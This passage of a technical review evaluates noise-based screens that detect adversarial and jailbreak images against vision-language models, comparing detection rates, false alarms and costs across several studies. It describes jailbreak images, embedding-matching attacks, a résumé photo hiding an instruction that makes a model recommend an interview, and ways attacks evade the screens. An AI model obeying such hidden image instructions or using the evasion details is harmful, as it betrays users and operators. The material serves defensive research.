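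On CIFAR-10 the test misses adversarial images instead. Raising the threshold to 0.4 lifts accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 28.75% to 52.36%, so many of them must have a τ above 0.2. The same change adds only 2.5 points on ImageNet. Using one threshold for all kinds of image would cause too many false alarms on some and too many misses on others.

### Stronger noise reverses the order

*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) repeated the measurement over a wider range of noise levels. It used a larger version of CLIP, eight datasets, and adversarial images made with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255. Under weak noise, the embeddings of adversarial images moved slightly less on average than those of benign images, as Xing and colleagues had found. As the noise grew, the adversarial embeddings began to move further than the benign ones, and then much further.

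The reversal also appeared with Gaussian noise and with changes to an image's colours or geometry. It held for attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Attacks designed only to change the image's embedding, without using any label, produced the same separation under strong noise.

Malik and colleagues describe an adversarial image as sitting in a small, fragile region of embedding space. Strong noise pushes it out of this region, but weak noise does not. Their measurements support at least the claim about strong noise. As they added more noise, the embeddings of adversarial images became steadily more like those of benign images with noise. The embedding of a strongly perturbed adversarial copy therefore moves much of the way back to where it was before the attack. A benign image has no such shift to reverse, which would explain why its embedding moves less.

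They turned this into a test that needs one extra run of the image encoder. It adds uniform noise of 24/255 and flags the image if its embedding moves more than 0.85. (Their formula doesn't divide by the embedding's length, so this number isn't comparable with the 0.2 above.) They then used the test to decide which images should receive the counterattack:

| Images that receive the counterattack | Benign images correct | Attacked images correct |
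|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| All | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| Those that move little under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Those that move a lot under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% |

With either test, the counterattack gives nearly its full benefit on attacked images, but the tests differ in how many benign images they send to it. The strong-noise test wrongly flagged 9.66% of benign images. Counterattacking every benign image lowers accuracy on them by 54.8 points, while using the weak-noise test lowers it by 14.4, which suggests that this test flags roughly 26% of them. The same calculation gives only 5% for the strong-noise test, about half the measured rate, so 26% may also be too low.

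Malik and colleagues chose the noise level and the threshold on the same eight datasets they used to report results, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. But the advantage held on ImageNet and four variants of it, where the average of benign and attacked accuracy rose from 56.1% to 66.2%. A false-positive rate near 10% is tolerable for a defence that relabels the images it flags, but it would be far too high for one that refuses them, because adversarial images are so rare in ordinary traffic that most of the refused images would be benign.

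The crossing also means that at some intermediate noise level, adversarial and benign images move about equally far on average, so the size of the movement would be little help in telling them apart. Measuring each image at both a weak and a strong noise level might avoid this problem, because an adversarial image's movement grows unusually fast between the two.

### The same sequence in captions

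Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in models that write text. They added Gaussian noise to images they had altered to make a model produce a chosen caption. In one example, the original image was a painting of three sunflowers, but the model described the altered version as a red and black bird on a tree branch. With noise at σ = 0.025, the caption described the bird sitting on a sunflower. With more noise, the bird disappeared from the caption, and the model described a large painting of three sunflowers in a field.

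Zhao and colleagues describe their altered images as "reasonably insensitive" to this kind of noise. They give examples but no rates, so the experiment can't show how often captions revert. It does suggest that the attacker's caption can survive weak noise, and that the caption may mix both pictures before it reverts.

To compare these experiments, the noise levels need a common scale. Uniform noise between −a and a has a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt{3}$, so noise of 4/255 corresponds to σ = 0.009. If all the studies measure σ with pixel values from 0 to 1, the findings line up as follows:

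| σ | What happens to adversarial images | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | CLIP's embedding moves less than for benign images | Xing and colleagues |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | ImageBind's label for the altered parachute returns to the true one | Salman and colleagues |
| 0.025 | A caption mixes the attacker's text with the real content | Zhao and colleagues |
| 0.054 | CLIP's embedding moves much more than for benign images | Malik and colleagues |
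| 0.109 | CLIP labels 60.5% of attacked images correctly, up from 0.01% | Malik and colleagues |

The models, attacks and budgets differ from row to row, so we can't use the table to locate the crossing point for any one model. But the order is what we would expect if noise level were the main reason for the conflicting reports. In Malik and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 recovered 60.4% of attacked images, almost exactly as many as uniform noise of similar strength, so whether the noise is Gaussian or uniform seems to matter little.

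### What noise level doesn't explain

The number of attack steps doesn't seem to determine how stable adversarial images are. Xing and colleagues used ten steps of PGD in their accuracy tests and Malik and colleagues used 100, but both found false stability under weak noise. Classifier results for DeepFool and FAB suggest that it matters more whether an attack continues after it has changed the label.

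Whether an adversarial image is less stable than a benign one can also depend on whether stability is measured by label or by embedding. If an adversarial image is just across the decision boundary, a tiny movement of its embedding can restore the true label. A benign image far from any boundary can keep its label even when its embedding moves much further. In that case, the adversarial image is less stable by label but more stable by embedding.

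Malik and colleagues found no meaningful difference in movement between adversarial and benign images in FARE and DeltaCLIP, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. That fits the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured in adversarially trained classifiers. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces τ on benign images by orders of magnitude. A threshold of 0.2 would then flag practically every image, so they compute τ with the original CLIP encoder even when defending a retrained one.

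Wu and colleagues nevertheless found that noise restores some labels on adversarially trained classifiers. The gains were largest for attacks that stop near the decision boundary, where a small movement can change the label. Malik and colleagues compared PGD and three other attacks with a fixed budget of 4/255, but they included no attack that searches for the smallest change, as FAB does. Such an attack may move the embedding too little for the strong-noise test to detect, although comparing labels could still detect it.

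## How does the test work on models that match images to labels?

The simplest test for a matching model, which Salman and colleagues built for ImageBind, compares the image's label with the label of a single copy with added Gaussian noise. The image passes if the two labels match, so the operator only chooses the noise level, σ, and has no threshold to set. The operator also doesn't need to know the correct label. A benign photograph that ImageBind mislabels still passes if its noisy copy gets the same wrong label.

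### How the researchers made the adversarial images

Their attack works on the embedding and does not use the label texts. It takes a photograph $x$ and a target photograph from another class, then searches for a change $\delta$ that makes the two embeddings match:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x_{\text{target}})\|^{2}$$

The gradient of this expression is approximately

$$J^{T}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

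The term in brackets is the remaining gap between the two embeddings, and $J^T$ converts that gap into a direction in pixel space. The attack moves the image a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gap and repeats. The procedure comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024), which also applied it to images of random pixels.

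Salman and colleagues chose a target for each class by averaging the embeddings of all the class's photographs and taking the photograph whose embedding was closest to the average. They then altered every Imagenette image to match the target of each of the nine other classes, which produced 120,546 altered images. A match took about 3,000 steps with a large step size and 25,000 with a small one. In a typical run, the cosine similarity between the altered image's embedding and the target's reached 0.98.

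Unlike PGD, embedding matching as used here has no attack budget, and it targets one point in embedding space. *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) used the same method to match ImageNet photographs to short toxic texts. The largest change to any pixel averaged between 0.03 and 0.09, depending on text length. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.09 is about 23/255, well above the usual attack budget. But very few pixels changed that much. About 4,500 changed by more than 0.03, and only 25 by more than 0.1.

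### Accuracy at each noise level

Salman and colleagues report detection accuracy on Imagenette at seven noise levels. The last column below is an inference from those figures, which assumes equal numbers of adversarial and benign images and only one kind of error at each end of the noise range.

| σ | Detection accuracy | What the accuracy implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | The screen flags nothing |
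| 0.03 | 64% | It flags about 28% of adversarial images and no benign ones |
| 0.04 | 100% | It makes no errors |
| 0.15 | 100% | It makes no errors |
| 0.3 | 100% | It makes no errors |
| 0.7 | 81% | It flags all adversarial images and about 38% of benign ones |
| 0.9 | 50% | It flags all or most images of both kinds |

At σ = 0.02, noisy copies of adversarial images keep the attacker's label, so the screen passes every image and is right only about the benign half. At σ = 0.9, the noise overwhelms the picture, and the screen may flag every image, which would also give 50% accuracy. Accuracy would be the same if ImageBind gave all the noisy copies one label, such as "church", because about a tenth of the images of each kind would already have that label and pass.

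At σ = 0.03, an accuracy of 64% implies that only about 28% of adversarial images changed label. This is harder to reconcile with the altered parachute image, most of whose copies returned to the true label at this level, but that image was probably more fragile than most. The share of adversarial images that changed label rises from about 28% to 100% between σ = 0.03 and σ = 0.04, which is again too abrupt for the linear model.

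The upper end of the range is also in doubt. According to the paper's text, no benign photograph changed its label at σ = 0.3, but one of its figures shows a copy at that level that ImageBind labelled "church". False alarms may therefore begin at about that level. Since detection collapses just below 0.04, a noise level near 0.1 looks safer than either end of the range.

### How far the 100% can be trusted

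Salman and colleagues do not report how many images they used in the detection test. If they screened 100 benign images without a false alarm, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. If they screened all 13,394 images in Imagenette, also without a false alarm, it would be below about 0.02%. An operator whose traffic is almost entirely benign could tolerate a rate of 0.02% but not 3%.

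They don't give the pixel scale of σ either. CLIP and ImageBind rescale pixel values before encoding them. Noise added after that step would be about a quarter as strong, relative to the picture, as noise with the same σ added to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who wants to reuse the recommended range would have to find it again by experiment.

Imagenette is also an easy dataset because its ten classes, which include a fish, a church, a golf ball and a chain saw, are unlikely to be confused. On a set of 20 classes that included several dog breeds, ImageBind's accuracy on benign images fell from 99.38% to 75.37%. It was 62.9% on classes drawn at random from MS-COCO and 68.88% on classes from Open Images. If a photograph of a dog matches two breeds almost equally well, even mild noise could change its label and cause a false alarm. Salman and colleagues write that they applied the test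 to various datasets, but they give accuracies only for Imagenette.

The user's choice of labels also affects the result, since the same photograph could pass with the labels "dog" and "church" and fail with the names of 20 dog breeds. An operator would have to recheck the false-positive rate whenever the labels changed.

These results come from one attack, and other attacks resist noise better. Xing and colleagues found that PGD images made against CLIP stop working only under fairly strong noise. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) reports similar resistance for a different attack on the answering model BLIP-2. Without noise, a score for how well the output fitted the picture was 30.4 for benign images and 20.3 for adversarial ones. Gaussian noise of 8/255, the same size as the attack, raised the adversarial score only to 22.7. Salman and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows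 about the screen and designs the image to keep its false label under noise.

Later papers from the group recommend the test without adding to the evidence. *Unaligning Everything* restates it but gives no new accuracy figures. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) used embedding matching to attack a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, lowering its accuracy from 81.3% to about 5%. They propose the same noise test as a remedy and call it reliable over a broad range of noise levels, but give no detection rates.

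### Measuring the embedding instead of the label

The group did publish figures for a version that measures how far the embedding moves. *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that uses CLIP to match stored photographs to landmarks such as "a fire hydrant". The group could send the robot along a different route by altering the photographs. To test detection, they used embedding matching to alter the photographs in a map with 278 locations, each with a front and a back view. They then added noise and measured the change in CLIP's embeddings.

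With σ = 0.00001 and a threshold of 0.203, the detector correctly classified 96.3% of a balanced sample. Its F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 96.1%. These two figures imply that it caught about 93% of the altered locations and wrongly flagged at most about 1% of the unaltered ones.

The noise level of σ = 0.00001, on a scale from 0 to 1, is surprisingly low, about 1/400 of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Islam and colleagues found a clear difference between altered and original photographs from σ = 0.0000001 to 0.002, well below the range of 0.04 to 0.3 that worked for labels. Part of the gap arises because it can take much less noise to shift an embedding than to change a label.

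It doesn't explain why Xing and colleagues found false stability in CLIP under uniform noise of 1/255, which corresponds to σ = 0.002, while Islam and colleagues found the opposite at noise levels up to that same σ. Embedding matching and PGD may leave images in places where the encoder responds differently, but neither study compared the two attacks. Until someone does, an operator can't assume that a large movement under very weak noise is a warning sign for both.

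### A trained detector that uses 70 general prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far built a detector that doesn't depend on the user's labels. It compares each image with 70 fixed prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The result is a list $s(x)$ of 70 similarities, one for each prompt. They call this pattern a response profile, and reduce it to 43 numbers:

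- 28 describe the seven groups, with the total of the positive similarities, the mean, the spread and the highest value for each.
- Two measure how evenly the response spreads over the groups and how far the strongest group leads the next.
- Eight measure whether prompts with similar meanings get similar responses.
- Two measure how far the responses in the two strongest groups lie from their averages on benign images.
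- Two measure stability when the image changes slightly.
- One is the length of the image's embedding. Since the formula uses an embedding already scaled to length 1, this number is the same for every image and can't help.

A small neural network with three hidden layers computes a score from these numbers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train it on benign and adversarial images without changing the vision-language model. The label-agreement test needs no such training.

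The stability features come from three altered copies of the image: one slightly shifted, one mildly blurred and one with a small change such as an adjustment of contrast. The detector therefore belongs to the wider family of screens that use perturbed copies, since it adds no random noise. Write $z(x)$ for the embedding scaled to length 1 and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of three alterations. The stability of the embedding is its average cosine similarity to the embeddings of the altered copies:

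$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} z(x)^{T}z(a(x))$$

The other feature is the average change in the list of prompt similarities:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\|s(x)-s(a(x))\|$$

If the alterations don't change an image's embedding, $S=1$ and $\Delta=0$. For one CIFAR-10 test image, Vashagh and Razavi-Far give $S=0.68$ and $\Delta=0.12$. A cosine of 0.68 corresponds to an angle of about 47 degrees, so even these weak alterations turned the embedding a long way. Two embeddings at that angle are about 0.8 apart, much more than the 0.12 change in the prompt similarities. Most of the movement was therefore in directions that barely affect those similarities, which is a reason to measure both $S$ and $\Delta$.

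Training also removes the need to know in advance whether adversarial images are more or less stable than clean ones. The network learns from its examples whether a high or a low $S$ is suspicious, and can combine $S$ with the other features. But it may fail on an attack that shifts stability in the opposite direction from the attacks in its training examples.

### What the stability features add

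Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured how much each group of features contributed on CIFAR-10, using PGD images and a CLIP-type model. In the table, "category features" are the first 30 numbers in the list above.

| Features | AUC | True-positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 94.69% | 74.10% |
| Category and distance from benign averages | 95.29% | 76.45% |
| Category and related prompts | 96.71% | 83.95% |
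| Category and stability | 97.78% | 88.25% |
| All except stability | 97.18% | 86.55% |
| All | 98.70% | 92.85% |

Adding the two stability numbers to the category features improves detection more than adding the eight numbers that compare related prompts. Even with all the other features present, the stability numbers raise the true-positive rate by more than six points. The ablation doesn't test a detector that uses stability alone, so it doesn't show how well the two numbers would work by themselves.

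A false-positive rate of 5% is also high for most uses. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial, the full detector would catch about nine of them and flag about 500 benign ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't give true-positive rates at lower false-positive rates.

### Attacks that the detector has not seen

An operator can't know in advance which attack to expect, so Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector only on PGD images and tested it on four other attacks. MI-FGSM is similar to PGD but carries momentum from one step to the next. Flow warps the image geometrically instead of changing each pixel value independently. The table shows the detector's AUC for each attack, averaged over three datasets and three image encoders.

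| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD only | Lowest of the nine results with PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4% | 96.8% | 92.20% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8% | 95.0% | 92.39% |
| C&W | 98.1% | 94.5% | 90.35% |
| Flow | 99.6% | 92.8% | 90.13% |

The detector works fairly well on attacks its network hasn't trained on, but the drop in performance is larger than it looks. For the Flow attack, the share of benign-adversarial pairs in which the benign image gets the higher score rises from about 0.4% to about 7%. Flow is the easiest attack to detect when the network has trained on it and the hardest when it hasn't, which suggests that the network partly learns features specific to a particular attack.

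The tests vary only the attack. The benign images used for training and testing come from the same dataset, so the tests don't measure how often the detector would flag ordinary photographs of another kind. An attacker who optimises against the detector lowers its average AUC much more than an unfamiliar attack does, to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another ten-class dataset.

The altered copies account for most of the running time. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, the full detector takes 29.27 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image because it runs the image encoder on the original and three copies. A version that uses only the original takes 12.83 milliseconds, so each copy adds about 5.5 milliseconds. Dropping the copies saves about 16 milliseconds per image, but going by the ablation, the detector then misses about 13% of PGD images instead of 7%, at a 5% false-positive rate.

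## How does the test work on models that answer in free text?

A model that answers in free text doesn't produce a label to compare across the noisy copies. Chat models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same unaltered image can produce two different texts. The test has to measure how much the answers differ in meaning and ignore differences in wording.

*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a screen of this kind for both images and text prompts, and a journal published a much larger version of the study in 2025. The image tests use MiniGPT-4. The method is based on the same premise as the label test for ImageBind, that small alterations disturb attacks more than benign inputs.

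### From eight answers to one decision

JailGuard works as follows:

1. Make $N$ altered copies of the image, eight by default.
2. Run the model on each copy and collect the $N$ answers.
3. Turn each answer into a vector, using the open language-processing library spaCy.
4. Compute the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between every two answers $i$ and $j$. This gives a table with one row per answer.
5. Divide each row by its sum, so that its entries add up to 1:

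$$Q_i(x)=\frac{S_{ix}}{\sum_{k} S_{ik}}$$

6. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between every two rows:

$$D_{ij}=\sum_{x=1}^{N}Q_i(x)\,\log\frac{Q_i(x)}{Q_j(x)}$$

7. Flag the image if any of these values reaches the threshold, which is 0.025 for images on MiniGPT-4.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical, and its value usually depends on which comes first. Each row of the table describes how one answer relates to all the others, so two answers have a large divergence if they resemble different answers in the group.

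Suppose every pair among three answers has a similarity of 0.95. Each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the first row is 1, 0.95, 0.95. Dividing by the row's sum, 2.9, gives 0.345, 0.328, 0.328. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order. The divergence between any two rows is about 0.001, so the image passes.

Now suppose that the first two answers have a similarity of 0.9, while the third has a similarity of only 0.2 with each of them. The rescaled rows are:

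| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.476 | 0.429 | 0.095 |
| Row 2 | 0.429 | 0.476 | 0.095 |
| Row 3 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.714 |

The divergence from row 1 to row 2 is 0.005, well below the threshold. The divergence from row 1 to row 3 is about 0.85, and from row 3 to row 1 it is about 1.11. Either of these last two values is enough to flag the image.

With eight answers, one odd answer can still get the image flagged. If seven answers have a similarity of 0.95 with one another, the image reaches the threshold once the eighth answer's similarity to them falls to about 0.71. If all eight differ equally from one another, the similarity of every pair has to fall to about 0.66. With only three answers, the corresponding figure is 0.76, so the effect of a given threshold depends on the number of copies.

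The choice of text vectors seems to matter little. When Zhang and colleagues replaced spaCy's medium-sized English model with its larger one or with BERT, a neural language model, average accuracy on 1,000 text prompts changed by less than two percentage points. Replacing the divergence with the mean squared difference between rows lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.2%.

By default, spaCy represents a text by the average of its word vectors. A refusal and a recipe have very different averages, but changing one sentence in a long answer may barely change its average, even if that sentence is the one the attacker cares about.

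### When every answer is a refusal

Suppose a jailbreak image works on the model, but none of its eight altered copies do. The model then refuses all eight copies in similar words, so the divergence between its answers is very low. The original image would pass the test even though it still works as a jailbreak.

JailGuard therefore has a second rule, which flags the input if every answer contains a typical refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", regardless of the divergence. This rule also flags an ordinary picture sent with a request that the model refuses every time, but the model would normally have refused that request anyway.

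Refusals alone are a poor signal of an attack. When Zhang and colleagues kept the altered copies of text prompts but replaced the divergence test with a search for refusal phrases in the combined answer, the true-positive rate fell from 86.1% to 41.8%. In one of their examples, only one of eight altered copies of a jailbreak prompt led to a refusal under SmoothLLM, an earlier defence for text prompts. SmoothLLM follows the majority, so it let the prompt through. The divergence test picks up such cases because the one refusal differs from the seven harmful answers.

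The second rule can miss attacks that don't aim at forbidden content. JailGuard compares the copies' answers with each other, not with the answer to the original image. If an attacker makes the model read a picture of sunflowers as a bird, and all eight alterations undo the attack, the copies' answers agree and contain no refusal, so the image passes and the model describes a bird. Adding the original's answer to the comparison would fix this. It would require one more answer, which the operator needs anyway if the image passes.

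### Ten ways to alter an image

JailGuard alters images in ten ways, none of which adds random noise to the pixel values. Four change the geometry by flipping the image horizontally, flipping it vertically, rotating it by a random angle, or enlarging a crop to the original size. A random mask hides part of the image. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail rather than adding it as Gaussian noise would.

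The other four change colours or brightness. Grayscale removes colour, and colour jitter randomly shifts properties such as brightness and contrast. Solarization inverts the pixel values above a certain brightness. Posterization reduces the number of colour levels, much as feature squeezing did for image classifiers.

The geometric argument about noise doesn't directly apply to rotation and blur. Noise leaves the attacker's pattern intact, but rotation moves it to different pixels, and blur can erase much of it. Disrupting the pattern in these ways can break an attack regardless of the curvature around the image. Rotation and blur also change a benign picture more systematically than noise does. For example, a model that reads a sign correctly may fail when the sign is upside down.

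By default, JailGuard mixes rotation, blur and posterization. Zhang and colleagues chose these three, and the probability of using each, based on results on a development set. They wanted to combine alterations that work at different levels, because an attack that survives one may fail under another.

### Results on images

The dataset contains 11,000 inputs and covers 15 attacks, 12 on text prompts and three on images. The researchers included only attacks that had succeeded against GPT-3.5 or MiniGPT-4. One image attack is a jailbreak that uses a computed pattern, the kind of adversarial image that noise-based screens were designed to detect. The other two write the attacker's words visibly on a generated picture or a blank one.

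With the default mix, JailGuard classified 82.9% of images correctly. It flagged 88.25% of attack images, and 74% of its flags were correct. These three percentages fit together only if the test set is 40% attack images and 60% benign ones, and all the published figures match a set of 400 and 600 images exactly. This also makes it possible to work out the false-positive rates, which the paper's results table doesn't list:

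| Alteration | Attack images flagged | Benign images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 78.0% | 19.3% | 79.6% |
| Vertical flip | 80.0% | 18.3% | 81.0% |
| Rotation | 77.3% | 17.8% | 80.2% |
| Crop and resize | 72.5% | 18.7% | 77.8% |
| Mask | 77.8% | 20.5% | 78.8% |
| Blur | 76.3% | 18.3% | 79.5% |
| Grayscale | 76.8% | 16.0% | 81.1% |
| Colour jitter | 76.5% | 22.8% | 76.9% |
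| Solarization | 78.3% | 22.7% | 77.7% |
| Posterization | 75.8% | 18.3% | 79.3% |
| Default mix | 88.3% | 20.7% | 82.9% |

A screen that passed every image would be right 60% of the time on this set, so 82.9% accuracy is a real improvement but still far from reliable. The false-positive rate is the larger problem. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial, the default mix would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 2,070 benign ones.

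The real performance may also be slightly worse than reported, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold on 70% of the dataset and the figures for 1,000 images seem to include that part. Accuracy on images is highest for thresholds between 0.01 and 0.03. With some alterations, such as the random mask, accuracy falls sharply as the threshold rises and then recovers, because many attack images and few benign ones have divergences in a narrow range. In those cases, a small error in the threshold could reduce accuracy a lot.

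The choice of alteration matters surprisingly little. Any single one flags between 72% and 80% of attack images. A flip can produce only one altered picture, so several of the eight copies must be identical, and any disagreement between the answers to identical copies presumably comes from the model's random choice of words. Yet flips work about as well as rotations, which differ from copy to copy. An attacked image may simply make the model less consistent from one run to the next. Running the model eight times on the unaltered image would test this, but the results table doesn't include that test.

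Mixing alterations raises detection by about 12 percentage points, but it also raises false alarms by nearly three. Rotation, blur and posterization each flag about 76 or 77% of attack images and 18% of benign ones when used alone, while the mix flags 88% of attack images and 21% of benign ones.

At least one of the three alterations, used alone, gets the right answer on all but 18 of the 171 images that the mix gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an ideal combination could reach 98.2% accuracy, which seems far too optimistic as a target. Each alteration alone is right about 80% of the time, so with three further attempts at least one will often be right by luck, and an operator can't know in advance which one is right.

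### An earlier test on adversarial images alone

The first version of the study used only 80 attack images and 80 benign ones, but all the attack images carried a computed jailbreak pattern. Depending on the alteration, JailGuard flagged between 70% and 81% of the attack images, about the same as in the larger test.

The false-positive rates were less consistent. Rotation produced no false alarms on the 80 benign images in the first version, but it wrongly flagged 17.8% of the 600 in the larger test. The threshold had risen from 0.0025 to 0.025, which by itself should have reduced false alarms, so something else must have changed. The benign images in the first version came from MiniGPT-4's own published data, and the model may have answered questions about them with unusual consistency.

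### How many copies to make

The screen flags an image if any two answers differ enough. Four answers give 12 ordered pairs to compare, eight give 56 and 32 give 992. Adding copies therefore raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, as it does in the label test.

Using four copies instead of eight lowered the default mix's true-positive rate on images from 88.25% to 72.5%, and its accuracy by 5.3 points to 77.6%. The false-positive rate, inferred from these figures, fell only from 20.7% to 19%. Halving the number of copies halves the extra computation, but the test then misses more than twice as many attack images and raises only slightly fewer false alarms.

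Zhang and colleagues also tried two to 32 copies on a sample of 200 images. The true-positive rate rose from 60% with two copies to 100% with 32. For most alterations, accuracy peaked at six to 14 copies and then declined, because benign inputs had more chances to produce an odd answer.

In one text example, the question is whether Antarctica is at the North or the South Pole. Over 70% of the altered prompts led to practically the same sentence. With enough copies, a few answers made the same point in very different words, and the divergence reached 0.11, more than five times the text threshold of 0.02. The text vectors don't separate wording from content well enough to prevent this.

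### Settings for one model

Zhang and colleagues warn that JailGuard's settings are specific to the model, and recommend that users tune the alterations and their probabilities on their own system before relying on JailGuard. The threshold probably needs tuning too, because a model that gives short, uniform answers will have lower divergences on every image than one that varies its phrasing. They also say that detection may be worse on attacks they didn't test.

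They advise against using a cheaper model to produce the answers being compared. A much weaker model may give erratic replies to any complicated prompt, which would cause false alarms. A stronger model may help. On 100 attack inputs, detection was 2 to 13 points higher with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, depending on the alteration. That test included no benign inputs, so the gain could have come with more false alarms.

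### Noisy copies and a majority answer

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses plain Gaussian noise on two newer open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The method starts like a screen, but it returns an answer instead of flagging the image. It makes nine noisy copies of the image with σ = 0.1 and collects ten answers, one for each copy and one for the original. The language model RoBERTa turns each answer into a vector, and a clustering algorithm splits the vectors into two groups. The user receives the answer closest to the centre of the larger group.

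The evaluation paired one adversarial image, computed separately for each model, with harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of unsafe prompts. A separate safety classifier judged the replies. Averaged over seven categories, the share of unsafe replies fell from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen. The effect on LLaVA varied greatly by category. The rate fell from 51.3% to 16.9% for fraud, but only from 54.1% to 45.9% for sexual content.

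We can learn little about the defence from the Qwen result, because the attack hardly worked on that model. The LLaVA result is more informative, but Su and colleagues don't list alongside it how often the model gives unsafe replies when shown an ordinary picture. LLaVA may answer many of these requests whatever the image, and we can't expect noise to prevent that.

On a subset of the harmful requests, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 58.8% without the defence to 30.9% at a noise level of σ = 0.1 and about 26% at σ = 0.3, with no consistent improvement beyond that. On benign questions about which objects a picture contains, Qwen's accuracy was highest between σ = 0.1 and 0.2 and declined gradually after 0.3. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, these noise levels are close to the upper part of the range that worked for ImageBind's labels.

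These results are encouraging but indirect evidence that the test would work as a screen. On LLaVA, the majority vote removed about 43% of the unsafe replies, but it still returns the attacker's answer whenever the attack works on most copies. A screen that flags any disagreement might catch more, because it would also flag attacks that fail on only two or three of the ten copies. It could also raise more false alarms for the same reason. The scores on benign questions don't settle this, because they show that the final answer was usually good, but not how often all ten answers agreed.

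### Going back to the embedding

A screen can also skip the text and look at the embedding from the answering model's image encoder. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, take this approach. They make several copies of the image with random parts masked, average the copies' embeddings, and subtract the embedding of the original:

$$h_r=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(C_i(x))\;-\;f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $t$ is the number of copies and $C_i$ is the $i$-th random mask. The vector $h_r$ shows how masking moves the embedding on average.

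The embedding tests for CLIP use the length of such an arrow, but Zhong and colleagues use its direction. They compute $h_r$ for between four and 32 known malicious images and average these into a reference arrow. They treat a new image as suspicious if its arrow has a high cosine similarity to the reference. The operator therefore needs a few examples of attacks, but doesn't need to know whether adversarial images move more or less than benign ones.

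The method also computes a second score, which needs no copies. It uses a Fourier transform to split the image into coarse and fine detail, then combines the ratio of fine to coarse detail with a measure of how evenly the image's content is spread over all scales. The final score, a weighted sum of this score and the embedding score, is used to decide whether to flag the image.

On LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, the researchers compared the average values of $h_r$ for benign and malicious images at each layer of the encoder. The two sets of averages were clearly separated over five repeated trials, and the gap widened as they included more images. They attribute the widening to averaging, which reduces random variation. Less variation makes an existing difference easier to see but shouldn't make it larger, so the widening needs another explanation.

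Using the embedding instead of comparing answers takes less computation, because the encoder has to process each copy but the language model doesn't have to write eight replies. Random differences in wording also no longer cause false alarms, and an image gets nearly the same score whatever question comes with it.

The embedding test may also suit attacks that make the model follow a hidden instruction while still doing what the user asks. Zhong and colleagues describe an applicant who hides an instruction in the photograph on a résumé, so that a model asked for a neutral summary recommends an interview. The summaries of different copies might differ in only one sentence, which a comparison of averaged word vectors could easily miss. The embedding test doesn't depend on that sentence, but it does depend on the reference images, so an attack that makes the embedding move in a different direction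 under masking could still pass.

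## How do noise-based screens compare with other detectors in accuracy and cost?

Most of the accuracy figures come from researchers testing their own screens. Several other groups have tested JailGuard, which compares a model's answers to eight altered copies of an image. Most of their results are worse than the 82.9% accuracy Zhang and colleagues reported. But nearly all of these groups had developed a competing detector, so we need to look closely at the attacks and benign inputs each one chose.

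### JailGuard and CIDER on the same attacks

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six jailbreak attacks and four defences on six open answering models, using the same 200 harmful requests throughout. Two of the defences, JailGuard and CIDER, are detectors.

CIDER measures how closely an image matches the question sent with it, before and after removing noise from the image. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Jailbreak Attack in VLMs via Cross-modality Information Detector* that a computed jailbreak pattern carries some of the meaning of the harmful request, which makes the image's embedding more similar to the request's. Removing noise should destroy part of the pattern and lower the similarity, but barely affect an ordinary photograph. CIDER runs 350 denoising steps, checks the similarity after every 50, and flags the image if the drop ever exceeds a threshold.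 It uses its own image and text encoders, taken from LLaVA, so it needs no access to the model it protects.

Weng and colleagues had the model refuse flagged inputs and answer the rest, then used a separate classifier to count harmful answers. The table shows how often four attacks with computed patterns succeeded, averaged over the six models.

| Attack | No defence | JailGuard | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
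| VisualAdv, budget 16/255 | 36.5% | 24.1% | 4.3% |
| VisualAdv, budget 64/255 | 36.6% | 26.5% | 12.0% |
| VisualAdv, no budget | 39.8% | 25.9% | 2.8% |
| ImgJP | 42.1% | 20.8% | 2.7% |

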